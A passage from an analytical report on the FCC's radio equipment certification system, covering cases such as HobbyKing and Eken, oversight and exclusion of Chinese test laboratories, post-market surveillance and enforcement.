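HobbyKing, an online shop for model aircraft and drones, sold transmitters that send video from a drone to its pilot. In January 2017 the ARRL, the amateur radio association that had opposed the full handover to TCBs, complained to the FCC that this equipment was "blatantly illegal at multiple levels". The FCC investigated. It fined HobbyKing $2,861,128 for marketing non-compliant equipment and failing to respond to the FCC's orders, and later refused to reconsider the fine, according to an ARRL report carried by TWIAR (2025), an amateur radio news service.

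Equipment built only for amateur radio frequencies generally needs no certification, because licensed amateurs are responsible for their own transmissions. HobbyKing's transmitters needed certification because they could also operate on other frequencies, including some that aircraft depend on for navigation and air traffic control. The missing certification mattered because ordinary measurements would have shown where the equipment could transmit.

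Laboratories and certifiers could not have caught HobbyKing, because nobody sent them the equipment. The remaining checks were at the border, in the shop and at the FCC, but an association of amateur radio users noticed the problem first. Amateurs knew how to recognise an illegal transmitter and had a reason to care about interference, while a buyer who just wanted clear pictures from a drone had much less reason to complain.

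The FCC's newer rules for online marketplaces would help with some cases like HobbyKing's. According to Lerman Senter, they extend the definition of marketing to platforms that list equipment and also provide services such as storage, packing or billing for the seller. A marketplace that must display a certified device's FCC identifier also has a reason to ask the seller for it. But HobbyKing sold through its own website, so no separate marketplace was involved. A seller can also copy an identifier from another device, so an identifier is useful only if somebody checks that it belongs to the product.

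Sales of uncertified transmitters are especially hard to count. The FCC's database only contains products whose makers applied for approval, so uncertified ones are missing. The number of complaints depends on how many people recognise a violation and report it. To find the true rate, the FCC would have to buy a random selection of transmitters from shops and websites and look up each one in the database.

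### A harm that the test does not cover

In February 2024 *Consumer Reports* described serious security flaws in doorbells that Eken made and online shops sold under several brand names. These flaws would have existed even if the address of Eken's agent had been correct. A person at the door could hold down the button, pair the doorbell with their own phone and take control of the camera. With the serial number, they could keep viewing still images without a password, even after the owner regained control. The doorbells also exposed the name of the home's Wi-Fi network. Eken later issued a software update to fix the flaws.

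Measuring radio power would not reveal any of this. A doorbell can transmit at the right frequency and strength and still send its pictures to a stalker. The only part of certification that deals with security is the Covered List, which bars equipment mainly because of who made it or where it was made. A TCB does not have to try to break into a doorbell made by a company that is not on the list.

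*Consumer Reports* also found that the doorbells lacked the visible FCC identifier that the rules require. A label check could have caught that violation, but adding the label would not have made the cameras more secure. A buyer might still take the identifier as a sign that a government agency had found the product safe, although the FCC forbids advertisers to suggest this.

A security test should catch a flaw like this, but the FCC's certification rules did not require one. In March 2024 the FCC adopted a separate cybersecurity label for household devices, but made it voluntary, so a manufacturer that neglects security can choose not to apply. The certification records cannot show how many approved cameras have similar flaws, because the laboratories do not look for them. Outside researchers do, but they tend to choose products they already suspect, so their findings don't show how common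 the flaws are either.

### The disputed phone tests of 2019

Whether a phone passes a test can depend on its distance from the body during the test. In August 2019 the *Chicago Tribune* published radio exposure measurements of 11 mobile phone models, which it had commissioned from an accredited laboratory. All the models were certified, but several exceeded the federal exposure limit. Apple's iPhone 7 measured above the limit and at more than twice the level Apple had reported to the FCC.

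The limit applies to the rate at which the body absorbs radio energy. For the head and trunk it is 1.6 watts per kilogram, averaged over any one gram of tissue. To measure the absorption rate, a laboratory has the phone transmit at full power against or near a container of liquid that absorbs radio energy much as the body does. A robot moves a small probe through the liquid to find the spot where absorption is highest.

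The body's absorption of radio energy rises steeply as a phone comes closer. For tests of phones carried on the body, the FCC let manufacturers leave a gap between phone and body, which varied between models. Apple used 5 millimetres for the iPhone 7, while some other manufacturers had used as much as 15. The *Tribune* had each phone tested at the distance its manufacturer had used, then had some of the tests repeated at 2 millimetres to represent a phone in a trouser pocket. At the shorter distance, readings went well above the limit.

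The smaller gap can explain the high readings at 2 millimetres, but not why the iPhone 7 failed in the first round, when the *Tribune* used the same distance as Apple. Apple objected that the laboratory had not set up its phones correctly. Some phones contain sensors that reduce the transmitter's power when they detect a body nearby, so a test that doesn't trigger them will give a higher reading than the phone would produce in use. The *Tribune* had the laboratory retest the phones with a change intended to activate the sensors. An iPhone 8 that had failed now passed, but the iPhone 7 still exceeded the limit.

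The FCC then ran its own tests and reported in December 2019 that every phone it tested complied. The *Tribune*'s results and the FCC's can both be accurate if the phones were transmitting at different power, or if individual phones of the same model varied. The most useful next step for the iPhone 7 would have been for both laboratories to test the same phone, with the same software and settings, and record whether its sensor had reduced the power. Without that comparison, the FCC's results are good evidence that its samples met the rule under its procedure, but they do not show what, if anything, went wrong in the *Tribune*'s test.

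If the *Tribune* was right about the iPhone 7, post-market surveillance should have found the excess before a newspaper did, but if the FCC was right, no layer of the system had failed. Either way, results from 11 models chosen by a newspaper don't show how often certified phones exceed the limit. The readings at 2 millimetres are a separate issue, because a phone can meet the limit at the distance the FCC approves and exceed it in a pocket. A certifier can check whether the laboratory used the approved distance, but only the FCC can change the rule.

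## Who checks the laboratories and certifiers?

SLG-CPC, the Dongguan laboratory that submitted identical data for different products, held a valid accreditation at the time. The FCC relies mostly on outside accreditation bodies to check laboratories and certifiers (TCBs). Since 2025 it has also excluded laboratories based on their ownership, and in October 2026 it voted to exclude others based on their location.

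### The chain of oversight

A laboratory that wants to test devices for certification applies to an accreditation body, which assesses it against ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for test laboratories. A TCB goes through a similar assessment against ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for certifiers. The accreditation bodies must repeat both assessments at least every two years. In its April 2026 order, the FCC counted 603 recognised laboratories and 39 TCBs.

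A TCB also needs a designating authority to put it forward. In the United States this is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. Other countries name their own authorities under mutual recognition agreements. The designating authority checks that the TCB meets the FCC's requirements, and the FCC then does its own review. Laboratories face less scrutiny. Under the FCC's rules, a laboratory accredited for the right types of equipment "shall be deemed competent" to test them.

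The FCC recognises four bodies that accredit laboratories in the United States and another 24, mostly government agencies, in countries with mutual recognition agreements. Only three bodies, all American, may accredit laboratories for the FCC in countries without an agreement, such as China and India. NIST runs one of the three, and no foreign body has ever applied for the role. An American organisation must therefore have accredited SLG-CPC, so a lenient Chinese accreditor cannot explain why the laboratory's copied reports went unnoticed.

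### What an accreditation visit can miss

ISO/IEC 17025 covers a laboratory's staff, equipment, test methods, records and impartiality. On a typical visit, an assessor who knows the field reads the laboratory's procedures, checks that its instruments are in calibration, questions the engineers, traces a few reports back to the raw readings and watches a test. For the Wi-Fi camera, the assessor might ask for the latest validation of the test chamber and watch an engineer search for the angle at which the camera radiates most strongly.

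An assessor's visit to a laboratory is a good way to find incompetence. An engineer who doesn't know how to set up the antenna will probably show it, and the date on an instrument's calibration label shows whether it is overdue. Dishonesty is harder to find, because engineers can follow the procedure while the assessor is in the room and skip it the following week.

Reading a sample of old reports is a weak way to detect copied data. Suppose a laboratory has written 300 reports, including 15 pairs with the same data, roughly the scale of the SLG-CPC case. An assessor who reads ten reports at random has about a two in three chance of picking at least one from these pairs. But a copied report looks normal on its own, and the chance that the ten include both reports from any pair is only about 1.5 per cent. The assessor would do better to ask for the instrument's original files for each report.

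When the FCC made accreditation compulsory in 2014, it reasoned that TCBs would then be reviewing data from "a competent organization", according to the Federal Register summary of the order. Accreditation does establish competence, but a competent organisation can still submit results for a test it never ran. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, which also relies on accredited laboratories, took a harsher view in January 2026, when it withdrew its acceptance of some Chinese laboratories. In a statement that the FCC quotes, it said it could not rely on "self-attestations or paper compliance alone" in countries without the rule of law.

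Accreditors also don't assess whether a laboratory is a security risk, and a visit to one site may not show where all the work is done. The American Association for Laboratory Accreditation, one of the three accreditors that work in China, told the FCC that a laboratory's employees might do some tasks remotely from another country. The FCC now requires laboratories and TCBs to report how many people do FCC work and where. LGAI, a Spanish testing company, thought the benefit was too small to justify the burden. The FCC estimated the total cost at about $16,000 a year, assuming that a bookkeeper at each organisation would need one hour every two years.

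The FCC has also told its staff to set up a confidential channel for reporting suspected violations. The Justice Department had suggested one because people in the industry may fear losing business if they complain openly. The channel could be more useful than another visit for catching copied reports, since an engineer who was told to reuse old data already knows about it.

### Warnings and withdrawal

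Until 2014, the only penalty the rules gave the FCC for a TCB's poor work was withdrawing its recognition. This would end the TCB's FCC business, which was too severe a response to a run of careless reviews. The 2014 order added milder steps, listed in its Federal Register summary. FCC staff first ask the TCB to correct the problem. While they wait, they can monitor its grants and set aside any mistaken ones within the usual 30 days. If the TCB's response is inadequate, they can require pre-approval guidance for all its applications for at least 30 days. If the problems continue, the FCC can refer the TCB to its accreditor and designating authority for investigation.

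The second of these steps is clever. The TCB loses customers because its approvals become slower than its competitors', but it stays in business, and FCC staff review its work in the meantime.

To remove a laboratory, the FCC gives notice, allows at least 30 days for a reply, opens a formal proceeding, takes a second reply and then decides. This took five months for Telecommunication Technology Labs (CTTL), a large laboratory in Beijing, even though nobody disputed the facts. The FCC gave notice on 8 September 2025, CTTL confirmed in October that the Chinese state owned it entirely, and the FCC issued its *Order Withdrawing Recognition as an Accredited Test Laboratory* (2026) on 12 February.

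The withdrawal applied only to tests that CTTL carried out after that date. The order did not affect the thousands of certifications to which CTTL's earlier tests had contributed. That makes more sense if the FCC was worried that the laboratory might pass on secrets or distort a result in future than if it thought CTTL's existing reports were false.

### Three grounds for exclusion

In its announcements, the FCC often groups its actions against laboratories under the name "Bad Labs". These actions rest on three different grounds, and evidence for one is not evidence for another.

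| Ground | What the FCC has to establish | Example | What would remove the objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad testing | The laboratory's reports are false or unreliable | SLG-CPC, where the FCC opened a case in June 2026 | Honest, competent testing |
| Foreign control | A prohibited government or company owns at least 10 per cent of the laboratory, or directs it | CTTL, removed in February 2026 | A change of ownership and control |
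| No trade reciprocity | The laboratory is in a country without a suitable agreement with the United States | Every laboratory in China, from December 2028 | An agreement between governments, or a move |

Only the first ground depends on how well the laboratory measures. The FCC based the SLG-CPC case on copied data and did not need to know who owned the laboratory, although Telecompaper's *FCC bars Chinese test lab from delivering US certification testing* described the case as part of a wider push against overseas laboratories in which the FCC has no confidence.

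### The ownership rules

In May 2025 the FCC barred laboratories, TCBs and accreditation bodies that a "prohibited entity" owns, controls or directs. The term covers governments that the Commerce Department has designated as foreign adversaries, including China's, and companies on the Covered List or several other federal lists, such as those for export controls, forced labour and links to the Chinese military. A stake of 10 per cent counts as ownership. A smaller stake can disqualify a laboratory if the holder has the power to decide important matters, even if it has never used it.

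Every recognised organisation must certify that no prohibited entity owns or controls it, and report any holding in it of 5 per cent or more. A false certification is grounds for withdrawing recognition. Garmin, which makes navigation devices, objected to the 30-day deadline for reporting changes, because investors in listed American companies disclose their holdings on a different timetable. In April 2026 the FCC agreed that for these companies the 30 days should start when the company learns of the new owner.

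By then the FCC had withdrawn, refused or let lapse the recognition of 23 laboratories. The April order lists them, but KSIGN (Guangdong) Testing appears twice, so there are 22 different names. Several look like joint ventures with Western testing companies, including UL-CCIC and TÜV Rheinland/CCIC (Ningbo). None of them was a telecommunication certification body (TCB).

CTTL argued that the FCC was acting for political reasons and had no evidence "relating to quality or technical competence". It also said that its work had never led to a security incident or a breach of a client's trust. The FCC did not try to show otherwise, but answered that it had settled the policy in May 2025 and that CTTL had admitted the only relevant fact.

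The FCC was applying its rule correctly, but CTTL had a point about the evidence. As evidence of the risk of theft, the FCC cited a book's account of how Apple executives reacted in April 2018 when they saw how closely new Chinese phones resembled the iPhone X. The iPhone X was already on sale by then, so a competitor could have bought one, and the FCC did not identify a laboratory as the source of any leak. But a laboratory that secretly passed a design to its government would be unlikely to leave a trace, so the lack of a known case is not very reassuring. The argument for the rule is mainly about opportunity, because laboratories see products months before launch and a state that owns a laboratory can ask it for favours.

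The FCC faced a harder case in November 2026, when it removed the Shenzhen branch of SGS-CSTC from its device testing program. D'Attaray (2026) reports in *FCC Removes Chinese Lab From Device Testing Program Over State-Owned Stake* that a subsidiary of the Swiss testing company SGS owned 85 per cent of the venture and a Chinese state company owned the other 15. The laboratory told the FCC that the state company did not control it, because SGS appointed seven of its ten directors and chose the general manager. The FCC replied that the 15 per cent stake was over the limit.

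If the laboratory described its board accurately, the state shareholder would have had trouble ordering it to do anything. The shareholder might still have had access to information, or some influence over individual employees, and the FCC would have found either very difficult to disprove. With a fixed ownership threshold, the agency does not have to investigate these possibilities. It can apply the rule from a shareholder register, and laboratories can know in advance whether they pass, but the rule also excludes some laboratories that a foreign state does not control. The venture could in principle get under the threshold if the state company sold a little over a third of its stake, although this would help only until the end of 2028.

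### The reciprocity rule

On 29 October 2026 the FCC voted to stop recognising laboratories, TCBs and accreditation bodies in "non-reciprocal economies" from 1 December 2028, according to Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to revoke FCC restrictions on China-based testing, certification bodies* (2026). In practice the change mainly affects laboratories, because the FCC already required foreign TCBs to be in countries with mutual recognition agreements and, as of April, had never recognised an accreditation body outside those countries. A laboratory in Shenzhen will lose recognition whether its owner is Chinese, Swiss or German.

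FCC chairman Brendan Carr defended the vote mostly on security grounds. Reuters quoted him as calling the laboratories "a critical gateway into American communications infrastructure" and warning that they could let insecure equipment into the country or steal designs. But reciprocity is a poor guide to security. The FCC's April proposal used the same test for reciprocity as for its Trusted Test Labs, so a country can qualify through a suitable trade agreement. The FCC's lists of trade partners include Nicaragua and Cambodia, which are also among the seven countries it named in 2025 when describing American export controls on military users. India, the Philippines and Thailand are missing from the April lists, and laboratories there would have to stop unless their governments reach an agreement in time.

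The trade argument for the rule is simpler. If American laboratories cannot test products for the Chinese market, the United States gives up some bargaining power by letting Chinese laboratories test products for the American market. The Hudson Institute, a think tank, made this argument to the FCC, and RF Safety Laboratory, a testing company, wanted to exclude laboratories in any country that requires products to be tested domestically. CKC Certification Services proposed that the United States first seek an agreement with China and restrict Chinese laboratories only if China refused.

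According to Xinhua, China's commerce ministry said that China had repeatedly proposed talks on mutual recognition and that the American side had "responded negatively". If so, Chinese laboratories will lose their FCC recognition because there is no agreement, even though their government offered to negotiate one. The ministry is an interested party and its statement gives no terms, so it does not show whether China would have accepted American test reports on an equal footing. The FCC could not have settled the matter alone, since the US Trade Representative generally negotiates these agreements.

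China's market regulator also told the FCC that the requirement to report where employees work broke the non-discrimination rules in Articles 2.1 and 5.1.1 of the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade. The FCC answered that these articles do not govern the accreditation of testing bodies. For Article 2.1 it quoted an older agreement, from 1979, and it did not quote Article 5.1.1, which does concern conformity assessment. The FCC may still be right, because Article 5.1.1 protects the suppliers of products, and a reporting duty for laboratories affects them only indirectly. A ban that forces manufacturers to send their products abroad for testing is easier to challenge under that article.

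### Dependence on Chinese laboratories

Chinese laboratories tested 82 per cent of devices in 2025, and American ones about 4 per cent. In 2024, American laboratories and those in countries with mutual recognition agreements together tested only about 16 per cent. If the number of devices stays the same, these laboratories will have to test about six times as many by December 2028, or new ones will have to open in countries that qualify.

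The testing company Element warned in July that replacing Chinese testing capacity "will not happen overnight". Chi (2026) reported Element's reasons in *US FCC vote to bar Chinese testing labs amounts to non-market tactic*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*. Chinese laboratories are close to the factories, which saves shipping and shortens development, and manufacturers may struggle to book less common tests elsewhere. A camera that fails a test in Shenzhen can go back to the factory that afternoon, but returning it from a laboratory in Ohio takes days, and a product often needs several attempts.

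The two-year delay is the FCC's main answer to this. In April it had asked about gentler ways to shift testing out of non-reciprocal countries, such as a fee of perhaps $20,000 for each device tested there, or a longer wait for approval. It had not estimated what moving testing to the United States would cost manufacturers because it considered the move voluntary, but that reason no longer applies under a ban.

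The Consumer Technology Association, whose members would pay for the move, said the FCC should concentrate on the testing itself and on checks of products already on sale, and should investigate any TCB that approved devices without proper tests. This would address bad testing directly, wherever it happened, but would not stop a laboratory that tested accurately from leaking designs, so the association and the FCC were partly arguing about different risks.

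Concentration also makes it harder for the FCC to act against laboratories. The agency acknowledged in April that its removal of 23 laboratories had already "reduced the supply of testing", although 603 remained. A regulator that depends on one country for four-fifths of its tests can remove a few laboratories there without much trouble, but if it found false reports at a hundred of them, it would have to either tolerate the problem or delay new products. Spreading the work over more countries would make that choice less difficult, whatever one thinks of the reasons for the ban.

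### Was testing limited to reciprocal countries before 2015?

The FCC presents the reciprocity rule as a return to an earlier policy. In a 30 April news release, the FCC (2026) said that until 2015 it "only allowed device testing and certification" in the United States or in countries with mutual recognition agreements. In a statement the FCC published the same day, Carr said this had been the practice "for decades".

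The part about decades cannot be right, because the earliest agreements the FCC lists date from May 1998, less than 17 years before 2015.

The claim about testing is wrong too, at least for certification. Before the 2014 order took effect, a laboratory could test transmitters for certification without accreditation if it was on an FCC list, as Ezurio's *How will the new FCC 14-208 changes impact testing for wireless products?* also notes. Only accredited laboratories had to be in countries with agreements, so a maker could have a transmitter tested by a listed laboratory in a country without an agreement.

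People who had to work with the 2014 order read it as a threat to laboratories in countries without agreements. The law firm Fish & Richardson warned in *FCC Revises Equipment Authorization Program* that these laboratories could not do certification testing under the new rules until the FCC recognised an accreditor for them, and that the FCC would accept reports from listed laboratories for only another 15 months. Motorola and the Telecommunications Industry Association asked the agency to reconsider, partly over how laboratories in such countries could get accreditation and how long they would have. The FCC partly granted their requests in 2016. The requests for more time suggest that these laboratories were in use.

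In its April 2026 order, the FCC said only that before 2014 it had not "recognized" laboratories from countries without agreements. This claim about formal recognition of accredited laboratories is consistent with the other evidence. In the news release, it became a claim about where testing could take place.

Nobody can say how much of the testing was already done in China before 2015, because no count exists of where devices were tested. But the rule that takes effect in 2028 will be stricter for radio transmitters than the one it is supposed to restore, because an unaccredited laboratory in Shenzhen will have no list to join.

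## What happens when a certified device turns out not to comply?

When the FCC stops recognising a laboratory, the devices the laboratory tested normally stay on sale. Somebody has to test them again to learn whether any break the rules. The FCC leaves most of this post-market surveillance to the TCBs that approved the devices.

### Retesting one approval in twenty

The FCC staff publication KDB 610077 sets out the procedure. Each calendar year, a TCB must test samples equal to at least 5 per cent of the radio approvals it grants, according to *KDB 610077 Market Surveillance Overview* (Tannahill, 2022), a presentation by a member of the FCC's laboratory staff to certifiers. The 5 per cent is based on granted applications, so a camera can count twice if its maker later files a change to the design. For radio exposure, the subject of the 2019 dispute over phones, the minimum is 1 per cent.

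The TCB has to test the device, not just read the label and the manual. It must check the requirements the device is most likely to fail, but it need not repeat every measurement.

If a TCB picks the Wi-Fi camera for testing, it can buy one, ask the maker to send one, or ask for a voucher to collect one from a shop at the maker's expense. Under the 2014 order, the maker can let the TCB choose a unit at random from the factory or warehouse instead of providing a voucher. If an ordinary unit needs special software for the test, the maker must supply it free. If the maker refuses to provide a sample or doesn't reply, the TCB must tell the FCC, which can block the maker's future approvals.

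Asking the maker for a sample is the weakest of these methods, because the maker can send a specially prepared unit, which dB Technology called a "golden sample" in its comments on the 2014 rules. Buying units from a shop has since helped the FCC check what makers say. Tennakoon (2023) told certifiers in *TCB Surveillance*, another staff presentation, that some devices had arrived for surveillance without the required label. The makers said that only the unit they had sent was affected, but FCC staff bought the same products and found no label on those either.

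### Why certifiers check their own decisions

Before adopting the 2014 order, the FCC asked whether one TCB should retest devices that another had approved. It decided that only the TCB that issued a grant may call in the device for retesting. The FCC feared that a TCB might raise doubts about a competitor's work "whether it is ultimately justified or not". CommLawBlog, a law firm's website, called this danger "excess zeal by competitors".

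The fear is reasonable because TCBs compete for the same manufacturers, and one that kept finding faults in a rival's approvals could use them to win customers. It could sometimes do so unfairly, since two careful laboratories can get slightly different readings from a device close to the limit.

But the rule makes each TCB check its own decisions, and dB Technology objected that a TCB has no incentive to fail a product it has already approved. A TCB can report a failure without embarrassment if the factory has switched to a cheaper part. An outside check would be most useful when the device never complied and the TCB overlooked an error in the report, because a failed retest then exposes the TCB's own mistake.

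The FCC responded that its staff may choose some of the devices that a TCB retests. This stops the TCB from picking only products that it expects to pass, but the TCB still arranges the test and interprets the result. The FCC could have better addressed the worry about competitors by picking both the device and a second TCB at random, so that no TCB could target a rival. The FCC could settle any dispute, as it already does when a maker contests a failed retest.

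The retest is often even less independent than the rule requires. The FCC's *OET Seeks Comment on Revisions to Post-Market Surveillance Procedures* (2026) disclosed that most surveillance samples go back to the laboratory that tested the device for certification, so a laboratory that faked the original report may also write the retest report.

### The odds of catching a bad laboratory

Suppose a laboratory has written bad reports on 33 models, the total that the FCC announced in the SLG-CPC case, and that TCBs retest a random 5 per cent of the models they approve. Each bad model then has a 95 per cent chance of escaping. The chance that all 33 escape is 0.95 to the power 33, or about 18 per cent, so the chance that TCBs draw at least one is

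1 − 0.95³³ ≈ 0.82, or 82 per cent.

A small random sample is much more likely to include a faked report from a laboratory that cheats often than from one that cheats rarely. The chance is 79 per cent for a laboratory that fakes reports on 30 models, the number on the FCC's list after duplicates are removed, and 5 per cent for one that fakes a single report.

The calculation assumes that every model has the same chance of selection, that one selection doesn't affect another, and that the TCB always gets its sample. The first assumption is the least realistic. Tannahill explained that TCBs are supposed to choose samples according to a plan that considers factors such as new technology, new laboratories and a product's history. Devices tested by a newly recognised laboratory might therefore be retested more often than those tested by an established one with a good record.

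A TCB that retests one of the 33 models may still not discover the forged report, because the retest measures the device, and the device may comply even though nobody tested it properly. If all 33 models comply, every retest will produce a pass and the forged reports may go unnoticed. If instead one model in five exceeds a limit and a retest always detects it, each of the 33 has a 1 per cent chance of being drawn and failing, and the chance of at least one failure is only about 28 per cent.

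The TCB must compare the new results with the original grant, which gives it another way to spot a forgery. If the laboratory copied the camera's readings from tests of a headset, the old report may show unwanted signals at frequencies where the camera produces none. A difference in signal strength alone is less suspicious, since two units of the same model vary a little. But the comparison is useless if the same laboratory does the retest and copies its old figures again.

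Even a failed retest might not lead anyone to the other 32 reports. The TCB would see one camera over the limit and could attribute it to a change in manufacturing, such as a new supplier's parts. The FCC said in 2014 that such changes caused most of the failures it investigated. To find the other reports, someone would have to suspect the laboratory and go through its other work.

### How many retested devices fail?

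The FCC wrote in 2014 that surveillance had found "the vast majority of devices to be compliant", but it gave no percentage. It was defending the 5 per cent surveillance rate against critics on both sides. Marcus Spectrum Solutions, citing experience with non-compliant devices, wanted a rate of 10 to 25 per cent. The TCB Council, which represents certifiers, said an earlier increase from 2 to 5 per cent had not reduced non-compliance.

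The council's point is weaker than it sounds, because testing more devices reduces the share that fail only if manufacturers take more care in expectation of a retest. A company that doesn't know its supplier has changed a part might not take more care, but a higher testing rate would still find more of the altered devices. The FCC said that neither side had given it enough evidence to change the rate.

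The FCC's later summaries report how well TCBs met their quotas:

| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals granted | 39,701 | 33,925 |
| TCBs | 41 | 39 |
| TCBs that did not meet surveillance requirements on time | 9 | 1 |
| Retests implied by a 5 per cent rate | about 1,985 | about 1,700 |

The figures in the last row are calculated, and the true number for 2023 was probably higher, because the FCC's *TCB Surveillance* (2024) noted that many TCBs had tested more than they had to. Punctuality did improve, but neither year's summary gives the number of devices that failed or the number of grants the FCC revoked as a result.

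In October 2023, Tennakoon said in another presentation, *TCB Surveillance* (2023), that the FCC had not received many reports of non-compliance that year. Few devices may have failed, or TCBs may have been slow to report failures, a problem Tennakoon had complained about six months earlier. Some TCBs had not followed up failures at all.

The FCC could settle much of this without any new testing. Every TCB must send it an annual summary listing the devices tested and any failures, so staff could calculate and publish a failure rate. The figures would show whether failures were rising and whether some TCBs hardly ever found any, but the rate would not be a fair estimate for all certified devices, because TCBs don't choose their samples at random.

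### The changes ordered in April 2026

In April 2026 the FCC agreed with commenters that it should take a more active part in surveillance. SGS North America, a testing company, had proposed that the FCC choose the devices, write to the manufacturers itself and decide when each case was closed. The FCC did not go that far, but it told its staff to revise the procedures from April 2022 and to start publishing significant cases of non-compliance.

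Publication could help TCBs identify careless laboratories, as well as embarrass manufacturers. TCBs now work largely from their own samples, so a TCB that finds a noncompliant device tested by a particular laboratory may not know that two other TCBs have found others tested there. A public list would let them see the pattern. But the order does not define what counts as "significant", and if the FCC leaves out devices that narrowly fail, the list will be of little use for this purpose.

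As a first step, the staff asked for comments on 20 May, with replies due by 6 July. They asked whether a different laboratory should do some of the retests, which would address the problem of a laboratory checking its own report. They also asked about testing devices "out of the box". At present the maker usually supplies a test mode, special software that holds the transmitter on one channel at a steady power. This makes measurement easier but may not show how the device behaves for an ordinary owner. Testers who switched on a shop-bought router and tried its menus might have found the country setting that got TP-Link into trouble.

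Another idea was to pick devices whose approved power is closest to the limit. This would help find unintentional failures, since a small change in the factory could push such a device over the limit. It would be less useful against fraud, because someone who invents a reading has no reason to invent one that barely passes. The staff did not specifically ask whether a second TCB should review the results.

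Each telecommunication certification body (TCB) has to retest a quota of devices within the calendar year, based on how many it approves that year. It can't know that number until the end of December, so a burst of applications before Christmas can leave it short of retests with no time to get more samples. Basing the quota on the previous year's approvals would fix this at almost no cost.

The TIC Council, a trade body for testing companies, also supported the confidential reporting channel in the April order, and the FCC noted that people might be especially afraid to speak publicly if a foreign state could retaliate. The channel could help with a problem that surveillance misses. If a TCB questions a suspicious report, the maker can take the application to another TCB, and the first may later see the device on sale with that competitor's approval. Through the channel, the first TCB could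 tell the FCC without publicly accusing a rival or a former customer. The order does not explain how the FCC would protect a source's identity or how quickly it would have to act on a tip.

In its April decision, the FCC instructed staff to set up a confidential reporting channel. The Federal Register (2026) summary, which says the decision "establishes confidential reporting channels", is therefore misleading. Most of the new rules took effect on 15 June, but that does not mean a channel was open by then. It is unclear whether staff have since opened one or finished the new surveillance procedures.

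### From a failed retest to a criminal case

If the Wi-Fi camera fails a retest, the TCB must immediately tell the maker and the FCC. The maker can see and challenge the results and the method. Within 30 days, the TCB must report to the FCC on what has been done and how it plans to resolve the problem. The maker might restore the original part, correct the software or stop selling the camera. Most cases probably end this way. In 2014 the FCC said it usually worked with the company until the device complied.

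If a manufacturer won't cooperate, the FCC can block it from getting new approvals by putting a hold on its grantee code, which identifies the company in every application. Staff did this to the makers whose shop-bought products turned out to lack labels. A hold may matter more than a fine to a manufacturer that releases new models every year, and the FCC can impose a hold without finding the company or taking it to court. It is much less of a deterrent to a company that plans to disappear and apply again under another name.

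Revocation removes the approval of the camera itself. Part 2 of the FCC's rules allows it if the application contained a false statement, the device does not meet the technical requirements, or the device was changed without authorization. The FCC ordinarily follows the procedure for revoking a radio station's licence, which gives the holder notice and a chance to be heard. The faster procedure for false statements about covered equipment took three weeks from opening to cancellation in the Odyssey drone case. In July 2026, the FCC's *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026) asked for comments on streamlining revocation further and on grants that expire after a fixed term.

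Revoking a certification makes further sales unlawful but does not recall the cameras already in people's homes. Cohen, Dippell and Everist, a firm that commented on the 2014 rules, wanted the FCC to take non-compliant products off the market immediately and give buyers refunds at the shop. The FCC decided that existing penalties were enough. A separate rule from October 2025 lets the FCC stop imports and sales of covered equipment it had previously approved, but owners may keep using what they have.

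This is a serious gap for interference, because the FCC has no list of the camera's owners. The sooner surveillance finds a noncompliant model, the fewer units remain in use after the FCC revokes the grant.

The FCC can also propose a fine. It sends the company a notice stating the alleged violation and the amount, considers the reply, and then decides whether to impose the fine. In the Eken doorbell case, it proposed the largest fine the law allowed. The government can also seek to seize equipment by bringing a case against the equipment itself (an *in rem* action), without having to bring its owner before the court. Seizure requires proof of a wilful and knowing violation, so it would not work against a company that had made an honest mistake.

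The FCC's most serious step is to refer a case to the Justice Department for prosecution. Knowingly making a false statement to a federal agency is a crime. In April 2026 the FCC said it would not hesitate to refer cases, especially those affecting national security. The precedent it cited was a 1964 case against a man who had lied in an application for a radio operator's permit. That case shows that lying to the FCC can lead to a conviction, but it is little evidence that prosecutors often pursue makers of radio equipment.

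### Why fines on foreign companies are hard to collect

If a company ignores an FCC fine, the Justice Department has to sue for the money in federal court, because the FCC cannot take it directly. The lawsuit requires the government to formally deliver legal papers to the company. If the company is abroad, this often means using the Hague Service Convention, a treaty under which an authority in the company's country delivers them. The process can be slow, and some countries have not joined the treaty.

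In its April 2026 order, the FCC cited several fines against foreign companies that had broken the equipment rules. It had been unable to deliver the papers for these fines in time. Even if the FCC won in court, it might not collect the money, because a company that ships its products from abroad may have no property in the United States, and foreign courts generally do not collect another country's penalties. The amounts in the FCC's press releases are therefore poor evidence of what such companies have paid.

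TP-Link did pay its $200,000, as part of a settlement. It had a well-known brand and a large American market to protect, which gave it more reason to stay on good terms with the regulator than a small, little-known seller has.

Every applicant must name an agent in the United States. The agent can accept legal papers, if the FCC can find them, but doesn't have to pay the fine. In July 2026 the FCC invited comments on requiring each certified device to have a liable party in the United States. That would make fines easier to collect if the party had money, but if a manufacturer could nominate a company with none, it would only make the papers easier to deliver. Requiring insurance or a deposit would solve this problem but would also raise costs for honest small manufacturers.

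### Making online marketplaces answerable

Many of these devices reach buyers through large online marketplaces, which are much easier for the FCC to find than the manufacturers. Under the wider definition of marketing in the July 2026 order, a marketplace may itself be breaking the rules if it offers another company's equipment that lacks a required authorization.

The order takes its definition of an online marketplace from the INFORM Consumers Act, which requires marketplaces to collect information about some of their sellers. The FCC did this partly so that marketplaces would not have to work with two definitions. But it based the duty on its own powers over radio equipment, and kept the right to depart from the Act's definition later.

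The duty to display a device's FCC identifier lets buyers and competitors look up the device. It helps less after a revocation, because the identifier on a listing does not change when the FCC cancels the grant, and few buyers will search a government database first. In October 2025 the FCC proposed that sellers periodically check whether authorizations were still valid, but the introduction to the July order does not list this among the rules adopted. If the FCC published revocations in a form that software can read, a marketplace could check them automatically and remove every listing for an affected device within hours, wherever the seller was.

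## Does it matter who chooses and pays the tester?

The maker of the Wi-Fi camera chooses and pays both the laboratory that tests the camera and the certifier (TCB) that approves it. This arrangement, usually called auditee-pays, is also normal for company accounts, credit ratings and food safety certificates.

### Why a paid tester might be lenient

The case against auditee-pays rests on four premises:

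1. The client chooses the tester and can choose a different one next time.
2. The tester's income comes from its clients.
3. A strict tester loses business to a lenient one.
4. The people harmed by a wrong result rarely find out about it.

If all four are true, testing will become more lenient over time even if nobody offers a bribe. A laboratory that insists on repeating a test after a doubtful reading may lose its client to one that accepts the reading, so the lenient laboratory grows.

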